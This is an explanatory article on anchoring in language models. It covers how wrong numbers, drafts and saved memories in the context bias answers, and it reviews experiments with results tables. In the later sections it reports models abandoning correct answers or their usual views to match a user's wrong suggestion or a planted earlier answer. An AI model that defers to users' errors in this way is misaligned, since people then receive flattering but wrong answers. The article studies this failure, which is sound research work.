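# Anchoring in language models: how an earlier wrong value biases later reasoning, and when a wrong memory is worse than none

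## What do anchoring, context and memory mean for a language model?

Anchoring in a language model is a shift in its answer or reasoning towards a value already in its input, compared with what the same model produces on the same problem without that value. The value can be a number in the question, a mistaken step in a worked solution, the model's own earlier answer, or a note that an assistant saved from a past conversation. The shift does no harm and often helps when the value is right, but a wrong value can make the model do worse than it would have without it.

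The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often make an estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little. In one demonstration, subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, and paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The starting value can also come from a person's own calculation. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while students who saw the same product written from 1 upwards gave 512 (the answer is 40,320). Presumably both groups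 multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so their partial result became the anchor.

For language models, it seems safest to use "anchoring" only for the measured shift in answers toward an earlier value. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) takes its tests and metrics from this psychological literature, but compares models with people "without presuming an identical underlying cognitive process".

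### How an earlier value becomes an input

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Course notes from Calvin University give the basic operation as P(next token | context), and most language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemma, work this way. A model answers questions the same way. In an example from Stanford's *Transformers and Large Language Models*, the input is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the answer comes from a word the model ranks as likely to come next.

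What matters for anchoring is the appending. Each new token joins the prefix from which the model generates the next one, as Wollowski (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explains in lecture slides. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × P(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

A model conditions every token it generates on a wrong value that was in the context from the start, but if it writes the wrong value itself as its fortieth token, only the tokens from the forty-first onwards are conditioned on it. The model cannot delete the value. It can write that an earlier figure was mistaken, as reasoning models (models trained to write out extended working before they answer) often do, but the context then contains both the figure and the retraction.

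This mechanism makes it possible for a wrong value in the input to influence the model at every step, but it doesn't prove that the value does any damage. A model can give a number in its input almost no weight. Only experiments can show how large the influence is and in which direction it goes.

The shopping bills in *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) illustrate the process. A customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The notebooks come to $28 and the pens to $18, so the total before tax is $46. If a note added to the problem wrongly gives the pens' total as $27, a model that uses this figure adds 28 and 27 and answers $55. The addition is correct and the whole $9 error comes from the note, so checking the last line finds nothing wrong. Only recomputing from the items (9 × 2) exposes the error. The items, with their quantities and prices, are the *source*: the facts from which anyone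 can recompute the answer. The source determines the total, but the items can't be recovered from the total, because many different bills add up to $55.

### What counts as context

Context is all the text available to a model when it produces its next output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* includes the response in progress in its definition. In an ordinary conversation, every user message and every reply stays in the context, so if a model answers $55 in its first reply, that figure is part of the input for its second. An early mistake can stay there for a long time, because several Claude models of mid-2026 accept up to a million tokens.

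One exception is the reasoning that Claude models can write in a separate block before they reply. Anthropic's software removes that block from the input to later turns, except while the model is still in the middle of using a tool, but leaves the reply in place. On the next turn, the input contains the bill and the $55 but not the steps that connected them. The model can still recompute the total because the items are in the user's first message. It is not obvious whether the removal helps or hurts, because the wrong steps are gone but the model can no longer use them to trace the error.

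### Memory is usually saved text

Memory here means text that the software saves from earlier interactions and places in the context of a later one. In present assistants, saving a memory usually does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) surveys the systems that do this for agents, which are models that act over many steps and use tools. The most common design keeps memory outside the model, in discrete units that people can inspect and edit. Other designs store memory in the model's weights or internal states, and the description above does not apply to them. In the most common design, software extracts material that looks useful, merges or discards entries over time, and fetches relevant ones when the agent has to act. The model receives this material in a form ready for use, such as snippets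 of text or a summary.

ChatGPT follows this pattern. Relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. In 2025, a security researcher found the saved memories, with timestamps, in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's messages (Embrace The Red, *How ChatGPT Remembers You*). OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a newer version that continually updates a broad summary, and for some users ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

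ChatGPT does not keep every detail of every conversation, so it might remember only the total from a shopping bill. Saved memories are stored separately from chats, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory that ChatGPT made from it. A wrong total can therefore remain after the chat containing the full bill is gone. OpenAI lets users correct or delete what ChatGPT remembers, so they can fix the total if they notice the mistake.

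Something similar can happen within a single conversation. When a long conversation nears the limit of the context window, Anthropic recommends compaction, in which its servers replace the earlier parts with a summary. If that summary keeps the $55 and drops the items, the model is in the same position as one that starts a new conversation with a bad note.

### Four ways for a wrong value to get in

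Anchoring experiments differ widely in what they put into the context, and results from one kind may not carry over to another.

The anchor most like the wheel of fortune is a number unrelated to the question. Huang and colleagues put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" in front of a question about the weight of a pelican. The same sentence in front of the shopping bill would probably have little effect, because the bill has an exact answer that is easy to calculate. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know, so their tests concern estimates made under uncertainty. A shift in those estimates does not show that a model would abandon a calculation it can do.

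A planted error is a wrong value that an experimenter puts into the context. In the cases that matter for reasoning, it bears directly on the problem, like the $27 for the pens. It can be a single figure, as in Kwon's bills, or an entire failed solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a model one or two incorrect drafts and tell it to verify each before writing its own solution. Planted errors are convenient because the experimenter knows which wrong value to look for and can vary it. The model also has everything it needs to get the answer right.

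However, a model that adopts the $27 may just be cooperating, since a user who supplies a subtotal usually wants the model to use it. The subtotal could even be right, if the shop charged more for the pens than the listed price. An explicit instruction to check the figure, like the one Cheng and colleagues give, removes much of this ambiguity.

A self-made error is one the model produces in its own working. For example, it writes 9 × 2 = 27 and carries on to $55, with the mistake now part of its context. The students' half-finished product is the human counterpart. Cheng and colleagues study one version of this, a loop in which the output of each attempt becomes the draft for the next. Self-made errors are more realistic than planted ones but harder to interpret. A model may slip repeatedly on a problem simply because the problem is hard for it, so a run of failures is not, on its own, evidence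 of anchoring.

The remaining case is a stored conclusion whose source is gone. Kwon ends the first conversation, opens a new one, and carries over only a short note. Kwon builds these notes from three fields: the items on the bill, the planted subtotal, and the total the model committed to. In the harshest version, the note gives only the total: "You concluded the total before tax was $55." The user then objects that the pens subtotal is wrong. But the context doesn't list the pens or any quantities or prices, so even a much stronger model, reasoning carefully, could not get from $55 to $46. Kwon calls such a memory "lossy"; "conclusion-only" is a plainer name.

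Information loss can look exactly like anchoring on a planted error, since in both cases the model may repeat $55 after a user points out the mistake. Kwon separates the two by what is left in the context. In anchoring, the model sticks to the wrong value even though the source information is still there, while in information loss that information is gone. A sharper correction might be enough if the items are still in context, but otherwise someone has to supply the items again or give the model the answer.

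### The clean-slate baseline

A wrong answer that follows a wrong value shows very little by itself, because the model might have failed anyway. Each of the four cases therefore needs a clean-slate baseline, which is the model's performance on the same problem without the suspect context. The term follows Cheng and colleagues, who compare solutions written after incorrect drafts with "clean-slate" solutions written with no additional context. For the bill, the comparisons look like this:

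| Case | What the context holds | Clean-slate comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated number | A line about a slot machine that stopped on 114, then the question | The question alone |
| Planted error | The bill, and a note that puts the pens at $27 | The bill alone |
| Self-made error | The bill, and the model's own earlier "9 × 2 = 27" | The bill alone, in a fresh conversation |
| Stored conclusion, source gone | A saved total of $55, no items, and a request for the corrected total | The same request with an empty memory |

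One run per condition is not enough. The software normally picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. Cheng and colleagues sample 16 answers per question. Huang and colleagues ask each of their unrelated-number questions 100 times with the number and 100 times without it.

Suppose a model gets the bill right in 95 runs out of 100 without the note, and in 70 with it. The note has cost 25 percentage points. (The 5 failures in the clean-slate runs are the model's ordinary error rate, and it would be unfair to blame the note for those.) Is the loss anchoring? That depends on where the new wrong answers fall. If they scatter over $44, $48 and $64, then the note may have distracted the model or muddled the problem. If they pile up at $55, the note has pulled the answer towards its own value. The quantity that captures this is a difference between two probabilities:

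P(answer is $55 | bill and note) − P(answer is $55 | bill alone)

A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of anchoring than a count of answers that match the planted value. But accuracy is easier to report, and many experiments report only that, so a drop is often the best evidence available.

Accuracy is not a useful way to compare a stored conclusion that gives only the total with the baseline of an empty memory. The source is missing from both, so the model cannot work out $46 from either. The two can still differ in whether the model states a wrong total or declines to answer.

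When a model forgets, a fact that would have led to the right answer no longer affects the output, either because the fact has left the context or because the model fails to retrieve it from there. Anchoring can happen without forgetting, since the answer can move towards $55 while all the items and prices are still in the context. Experimenters can test for the two failures separately.

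## Does an arbitrary number in the prompt shift a model's estimate?

The usual test asks a model the same estimation question with no anchor, with a low anchor and with a high anchor. The answers without an anchor are the baseline. If answers fall below the baseline with the low anchor and rise above it with the high anchor, the number has shifted the estimate. The question has to be one the model can't answer from memory, such as how many fjords Norway has.

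Experimenters present the number in two ways. In one, the model has to compare the quantity with the anchor before estimating it. Huang and colleagues ask whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, take a one-word reply, and then ask for the number with the first exchange still in the context. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) adds an instruction to the control prompt to make this comparison first. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) reuses Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations, with their anchors of 10 and 65, and then raises both anchors in steps of five, up to 35 and 90. The shifted pairs are a useful check because the models' training data may well include descriptions of the original experiment.

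In the other design, the number merely appears before the question, like the 114 on the slot machine before the question about the pelican. A shift in the estimate is easier to interpret here because the number is unrelated to the answer. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords probably had a reason for picking 2,500, so a model could reasonably treat that number as a hint.

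### The anchoring index

Psychologists measure the size of the effect with the anchoring index, which Huang and colleagues take from work by Jacowitz and Kahneman in 1995:

index = (median estimate under the high anchor − median estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 100 and 500 and the median estimates are 220 and 380, the estimates are 160 apart and the anchors 400 apart, so the index is 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4. An index of 0 means that the anchors have no effect on the estimates, and an index of 1 means that the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. A negative index means that the higher anchor produces the lower estimate. Human subjects usually score between about 0.4 and 0.6.

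The index leaves out the baseline, so it doesn't show how much each anchor moved the estimate. If the median without an anchor was 240 in this example, the low anchor moved the estimate by 20 out of a possible 140, or 14%, while the high anchor moved it by 140 out of a possible 260, or 54%. The index also depends on how extreme the anchors are. With anchors of 100 and 5,000 and medians of 220 and 710, the index is only 0.1, although the median with the high anchor is more than three times the median with the low one. Comparing indices from two experiments is therefore risky unless they used similar anchors.

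### Early results from 2024 and 2025

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) used facts and expert opinions as hints and found that anchoring was common. The stronger GPT models stayed anchored even with prompts designed to prevent it.

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025, on questions that they wrote with the help of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then checked by hand. Sixty questions used the comparison design and 40 used an irrelevant number. For the comparison questions they asked each version 100 times (30 for Qwen3, to save money) and counted a question as anchored if the high and low groups differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. For the irrelevant numbers they required a significant difference from the answers without the number and an average change of more than 20%. Some of the results:

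| Model | Index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models are anchored at least as much as people. Their figures only just support this. Five of the 11 models scored below the human range, four within it and two above it. The two above it had between 1 and 7 billion parameters. In the stronger models, the irrelevant numbers had much less effect than the comparisons. For Qwen3, 5% is two questions out of 40.

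Some of the scoring probably inflates the effect. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index, so a question on which the answers moved away from the anchors counts the same as one on which they moved towards them, and random variation can only push the average up. The measure for irrelevant numbers also ignores direction, recording how far the answer changed but not whether it moved towards 114. A sentence about a slot machine might just make a small model's answers erratic, which would be a defect but not anchoring.

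The reasoning models have the lowest indices, though DeepSeek-R1's 0.28 and Qwen3's 0.32 are not far from GPT-4o's 0.34. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the prompt told every model to answer concisely and avoid full sentences. That left the ordinary models little room for working, while the reasoning models could still think before they replied. Takenami and colleagues (2025) also observed less anchoring in reasoning models in price negotiations.

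DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions where its answer was anchored than on the others. Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings in other information, which dilutes the anchor. That may be right, but it is also possible that the model has little other information to use on the hardest questions, so it both mentions the anchor and relies on it.

They also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 successive layers, using a method called activation patching. They run the model normally and save its internal values, run it again on a corrupted input, and then repeat the corrupted run with the saved value for one word at one layer restored. If the original answer returns, that value mattered. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and no more than the words naming the subject of the question.

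Huang and colleagues call the effect "shallow" for this reason. The word could mislead, because an effect that starts in an early layer need not be weak or easy to remove. The model may copy the number's influence to later words in its early layers, and restoring the values at the number after that would change nothing. The researchers also traced only ten questions, all chosen because the model was anchored on them. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman have since traced the circuits involved in more than one model family, in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026).

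### Confidence matters more than being right

All these questions were meant to be unfamiliar to the models, and one would expect an anchor to have the most effect on unfamiliar questions. This might suggest that anchoring comes from a lack of knowledge and disappears as models learn more facts.

In a paper for ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman found that models are less susceptible to an anchor when they are more confident, even if they are wrong. Models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate. They describe anchoring as a failure of robustness, which depends on how strongly the model favours its current answers.

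A calculation with invented numbers shows why confidence could have this effect. Suppose a model is choosing between its own answer and one close to the anchor, and assume the anchor multiplies the odds of the second answer by four, however confident the model is. If the model starts with a 99% chance of giving its own answer, the chance of the anchored answer rises from 1% to 4%. If it starts at 60%, the chance of the anchored answer rises from 40% to 73%, so the model's most likely answer changes. The calculation does not depend on which answer is true.

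This fits with what Valencia-Clavijo found in the probabilities that open models assign to their possible answers. The anchors shifted the whole distribution. An experiment that looks only at final answers can miss such a shift when the model is confident, because the same answer stays the most probable. This may have happened in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a pricing experiment from 2025. It reports an index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while each of the other models gave the same price in every run, whatever the anchor. That result is weak evidence of how those models would behave on a question they found harder.

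Owusu and Feldman also found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changes the relation between confidence and susceptibility. A developer therefore can't assume that the relation measured on the raw model holds for the finished product.

They also found that high anchors shift estimates more than low ones. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since an estimate of 240 kilograms can fall by at most 240 but can rise without limit. Measuring the change as a ratio removes that asymmetry, because halving and doubling then count as equal changes.

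If confidence protects a model from misleading numbers in the prompt, a model that is confident in a wrong estimate will presumably ignore a correct number too.

### Is the model just taking a hint?

These results don't necessarily show a bias, because people usually have a reason for putting a number in a question. A model that takes 2,500 into account in the fjord question may be making sensible use of the only evidence it has, and a model that ignored every number in its prompt would be useless. This explanation is most plausible for the comparison questions and the expert hints, and much less plausible when the number comes from a slot machine.

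The best way to test this is to keep the number fixed and change only its stated source. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this in October and November 2026 with 50 factual questions, 30 of them from Huang and colleagues' set. The anchors were the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5, so a true value of 300 gave anchors of 450 and 200. In one version, the prompt presented the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. In the other, the prompt attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source".

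Jhang calculates the index from logarithms, so that it measures ratios:

index = [ln(estimate under the high anchor) − ln(estimate under the low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The high anchor is always 2.25 times the low one. If a model answers 360 and 250 in the example, their ratio is 1.44, and the index is ln 1.44 ÷ ln 2.25 = 0.45. The table gives each model's average index when it answers directly, with 95% intervals in brackets. The second column shows how often the model had already learned the true value, judged from 20 estimates on a separate development set.

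| Model | Truths already known | "Random" number | "Reliable" number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
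| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence so far on recent commercial models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely changed their estimates when told that the number was random. But when the same numbers came with a recommendation, their estimates were roughly 40% to 50% higher under the high anchor than under the low one. The objection is therefore largely right about these models, which respond mostly to the claim that the number is reliable.

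The result for random numbers is limited because these models already knew most of the answers, and Owusu and Feldman's work suggests that anchors should have the least effect in that case. Jhang's data don't show how a random number affects GPT-6.1 Sol when it is really unsure of the answer. The two models that knew less, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, have intervals wide enough to include both no effect and a very large one. The index for each question is based on a single answer under each anchor, so one erratic reply can change it substantially.

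GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have sometimes given up a correct answer for a wrong number labelled "reliable". If it had kept to the 80% of answers it knew and followed the source completely on the rest, its average index would have been about 0.2, but it was 0.43. This is only a rough check, because the 80% figure comes from other questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the "reliable" source less at its high reasoning setting than at its low one, but the intervals overlap, and part of the high-reasoning run took place later and under a different schedule.

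Jhang's experiment may also explain why the earlier studies disagree. Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models stayed anchored, while Huang and colleagues found that larger models were anchored less. Lou and Sun's hints included facts and expert opinions, and a more capable model may be better at both using hints and ignoring noise. But models and prompts both changed between 2024 and late 2026, so we can't tell how much of the near-zero result for random numbers comes from better models and how much from telling them outright that the number was random.

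The "Donation Bet" questions in *Value Leakage* (2026) ask for an estimate and name a threshold, with an answer on one side of it counting as the good outcome. Claude Opus 4.8, at a high reasoning setting, usually gave much higher estimates when the threshold was high (the 80th percentile) than when it was low (the 20th). The threshold is a plausible-looking number with no stated origin, and it acted as an anchor despite the extended reasoning.

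Numbers can have a similar effect on ratings. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) placed the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in 700 images and had six models score the images. The number in the image explained 18% to 77% of the variance in scores, depending on the model. These effects are large, but a model could easily mistake a number from 0 to 10 for a rating somebody had already given.

When a model grades other models' work, its prompt may in practice include an earlier rating. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a prompt with earlier scores lowered the ratings that seven of eight models gave, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell the most, by 0.7 points. The prompt also framed the task as a revision. This framing without the scores generally had a smaller effect, but the full prompt added other details besides the scores, so the scores alone may not explain the rest of the drop.

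## What happens when a wrong answer to the same problem is in the context?

Most models do worse, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the model and on what the prompt asks it to do with the wrong answer. The numbers in the previous section mainly shifted estimates models were unsure about. A wrong solution is a harder test because it bears directly on a problem the model can often solve on its own.

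### Adding a wrong draft to the prompt

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: the 2024 and 2025 editions of two mathematics contests (AIME and HMMT), two sets of multiple-choice exam questions (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux), a test of reasoning about code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. For each task, they ran the open models without a draft and took the wrong drafts from the three best, so the mistakes were ones that capable models make. They kept only the problems on which these three models had given at least two right and two wrong answers, which left 10 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 21 of the 30 HMMT problems from 2025.

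Each model answered each problem 16 times with no draft, 16 with one wrong draft and 16 with two. The drafts contained the written solution but not the extended reasoning behind it. The prompt's instructions were to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, write a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", and then produce a full solution, reusing any sound ideas. The table shows accuracy (%) on the ten AIME problems from 2024. Its last two columns come from variants of the one-draft prompt.

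| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One draft, no instruction to check | One draft, labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 41.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
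| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 66.9 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | – | – |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost two-thirds of its accuracy with one wrong draft in its context. Gemini 3 Pro gave 158 right answers out of 160 both with and without the draft. Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the contest problems and often more on other problems. For example, Qwen3-32B fell from 70.6% to 22.0% on MMLU-Redux with two wrong drafts. A few weak models did slightly better with drafts on the 2024 HMMT problems, perhaps because a stronger model's failed solution still contained useful steps.

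Ten is a small number of problems for comparing models. The confidence intervals, mostly one to two points either side, look too narrow for 160 answers to ten problems. A 34-point drop is too large for this uncertainty to matter, but GPT-5's drop with one draft is a difference of a single answer.

The results for the strongest models are also the least certain. To save money, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the contests, and the Gemini models were already close to 100% on some of them. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are identical in six of twelve cells, including all three for AIME 2025, which may be a copying error. GPT-5's score still fell from 91.1% to 84.8% on HMMT 2025.

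Selecting the problems this way makes the losses look larger than they would be over a whole contest. If wrong drafts had no effect on the other 20 AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B's loss would shrink from 34 points to about 11. But a model will rarely have a wrong draft in its context for a problem it almost never fails, so the selected problems are the ones where wrong drafts matter in practice.

A bigger difficulty is that the one-draft prompt also tells the model to check the draft, while the clean-slate prompt contains only the problem and a request to think step by step. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft but left the draft in place, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3% instead of 17.5%. The draft alone therefore lowered its accuracy by about 11 points, and the instruction lowered it by another 24. GPT-OSS-120B shows the same pattern on AIME, while the Nemotron and Qwen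 models score about the same with or without the instruction. On GPQA-Diamond, Nemotron-32B did worse without it (39.4% against 49.4%). So the drop to 17.5% is a poor estimate of how much a wrong draft alone lowers accuracy.

The researchers also tried up to four drafts, some right and some wrong. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of wrong drafts grew, and correct drafts generally raised it. When most of the drafts were wrong, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-32B could struggle on the code and GPQA questions even with one correct draft.

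### Refinement that lowers accuracy

Many systems ask a model to improve its own earlier answer. Cheng and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that wrong drafts harmed most, by using each of its answers as the draft for its next attempt. Accuracy, averaged over 16 runs, gradually declined with successive attempts. Accuracy under majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers, steadily improved with more samples.

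This decline requires the model to turn right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrects wrong ones. Failing to repair wrong drafts isn't enough, because a model that copied every draft exactly would stay at its starting accuracy.

Suppose, using the AIME figures, that 52% of a model's first drafts are right and that it corrects 17.5% of the wrong ones. The corrections add 0.48 × 17.5 = 8.4 points to accuracy in the next round, so accuracy falls only if the model also replaces more than 8.4 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 16% of its correct drafts with wrong answers. Anchoring on wrong drafts explains why corrections are rare, but not why GPT-OSS-20B gave up correct answers.

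### How much of the draft does the model copy?

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to measure how closely new attempts resemble the draft. In this game, the player combines four numbers, using each once, with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where the branches meet. The *tree edit distance* between two attempts is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change adds, deletes or relabels one node.

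Take the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, and a wrong draft that reads 6 × 3 + 4 − 2, which makes 20. The correct answer 6 × 3 + 4 + 2 is one change away, because only the last sign differs. Another correct answer, (6 × 4) × (3 − 2), is five changes away:

- relabel the 3 as 4 and the 4 as 3 (two changes)
- delete the plus
- relabel the final minus as a multiplication
- add a new minus that joins the 3 and the 2.

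Both answers are right, so the distance measures resemblance and not quality.

The researchers measured how close a model's answers were to each wrong draft, both when the model had seen the draft and when it was given no draft. They needed the no-draft answers as a baseline because two attempts at the same puzzle resemble each other to some extent anyway. Answers written after seeing the draft were significantly closer to it. This was still true when the researchers deleted the sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas, so the model was not merely following that instruction.

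Cheng and colleagues conclude that the draft distorts the model's reasoning as well as its score. The measurement supports a slightly weaker claim, because it compares only the final expressions and not the search that led to them. The average distance can fall because many answers resemble the draft slightly more or because a minority copy it outright. An answer can also resemble the draft for a good reason, since the quickest way to fix 6 × 3 + 4 − 2 is to change one sign.

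Models also copy the structure of correct solutions. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) used a simple programming exercise that asks whether one swap can put three letters in the order "abc". They wrote a correct but clumsy program that lists the answer for every possible ordering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrote such a program in 50 attempts without seeing theirs. After seeing it, the model did so in all 50 attempts, whether the program was presented as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answer. GPT-4.1 copied the approach 50 times when it was presented as the user's, but only once when it was presented as the model's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro never copied it.

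### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

To test whether models follow wrong drafts only because they don't notice the mistakes, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the one-draft prompt so that it repeatedly called the draft "INCORRECT" and told the model not to copy its final answer. On AIME, the Qwen and Nemotron models recovered some of their accuracy, GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 43.8% to 25.0% (last column of the table). In the Game of 24, answers were still closer to the draft than clean-slate answers were.

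On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues note that this benchmark tests knowledge more than reasoning. A simpler reason may be that the label rules out one of the multiple-choice options, probably a tempting one, since a capable model chose it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ruling one out barely helps.

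The researchers also looked separately at the ordinary one-draft runs in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. In those runs, GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, still far below its 51.9% with no draft. Nemotron-32B scored 93.3%, above its baseline of 83.8%. The filter favours runs that were already going well, so Nemotron-32B's higher score doesn't show that the wrong draft helped it. The GPT-OSS-20B result is more convincing because its accuracy stayed low despite this bias.

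In the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 78.3% with no draft and 41.6% with one wrong draft, but 79.0% in the runs where it explicitly rejected the draft. The other five models with available figures also came within about eight points of their no-draft baselines when they rejected it. Most of the lost accuracy seems to have come from runs in which the model failed to reject the draft, even though checking it takes three steps of arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues argue that failed checking cannot fully explain the harm. That seems right for GPT-OSS-20B on contest mathematics, but failed checking may explain most of the harm in the Game of 24.

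Even when a model correctly rejected a wrong draft, its answer still generally resembled that draft. So a wrong draft can influence how a model solves a problem without making the solution wrong.

### Suggested answers and invented histories

People usually give a model a wrong answer by mentioning what they think the answer is, or by not objecting when the model gets it wrong, rather than by writing out a full draft. Nam and colleagues simulated both situations with ten models. In one version, the user's question ended with "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In the other, the researchers wrote earlier turns in which the user asked the same question one or more times and the assistant gave the same wrong answer each time. The user then asked again without comment.

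Three commercial models answered 43 geometry problems. The planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake. The models also said yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be free to track their staff. For these, the planted view was the one the model normally rejected. The table shows accuracy on the geometry problems and how often the models departed from their usual view (both in %).

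| Model | Geometry, nothing planted | User's suggestion | Own "earlier answer", twice | Claims, nothing planted | User's view | Own "earlier view", twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 1.8 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 4.1 | 24.6 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 41.3 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 22.9 |

Nam and colleagues report that accuracy in geometry fell by 39% after a user's error and by 37% after the assistant's. These figures are each model's loss as a share of its starting accuracy, averaged over the three models. In percentage points, the average losses were 22 and 20. The 45% and 36% falls they report for programming are probably relative too, because each model was tested on 50 problems it had just failed, and a loss of 45 points would require it to solve nearly half of them on a second try.

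Three small open models (2 to 4 billion parameters) lost 6 to 17 points of average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests after one wrong earlier answer, and 16 to 25 points after five. The paper gives these as relative drops of 10–42% and 24–62%. More repetitions almost always lowered accuracy further, but the size of the drop varied a lot between tests. With five repetitions, Qwen3-4B fell from 97.0% to 95.2% on school science questions and from 40.9% to 15.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

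### What share of the wrong answers copy the planted one?

For the multiple-choice questions, Nam and colleagues chose the planted answer at random from the wrong options. This makes the result easier to interpret, although the model might never have considered the option chosen. If the planted answer had no influence, it would match a third of the model's wrong answers on a question with four options, even if the model strongly preferred one wrong option, because each of the three was equally likely to be planted. The geometry problems don't have this advantage, because a model will often repeat its most common mistake anyway.

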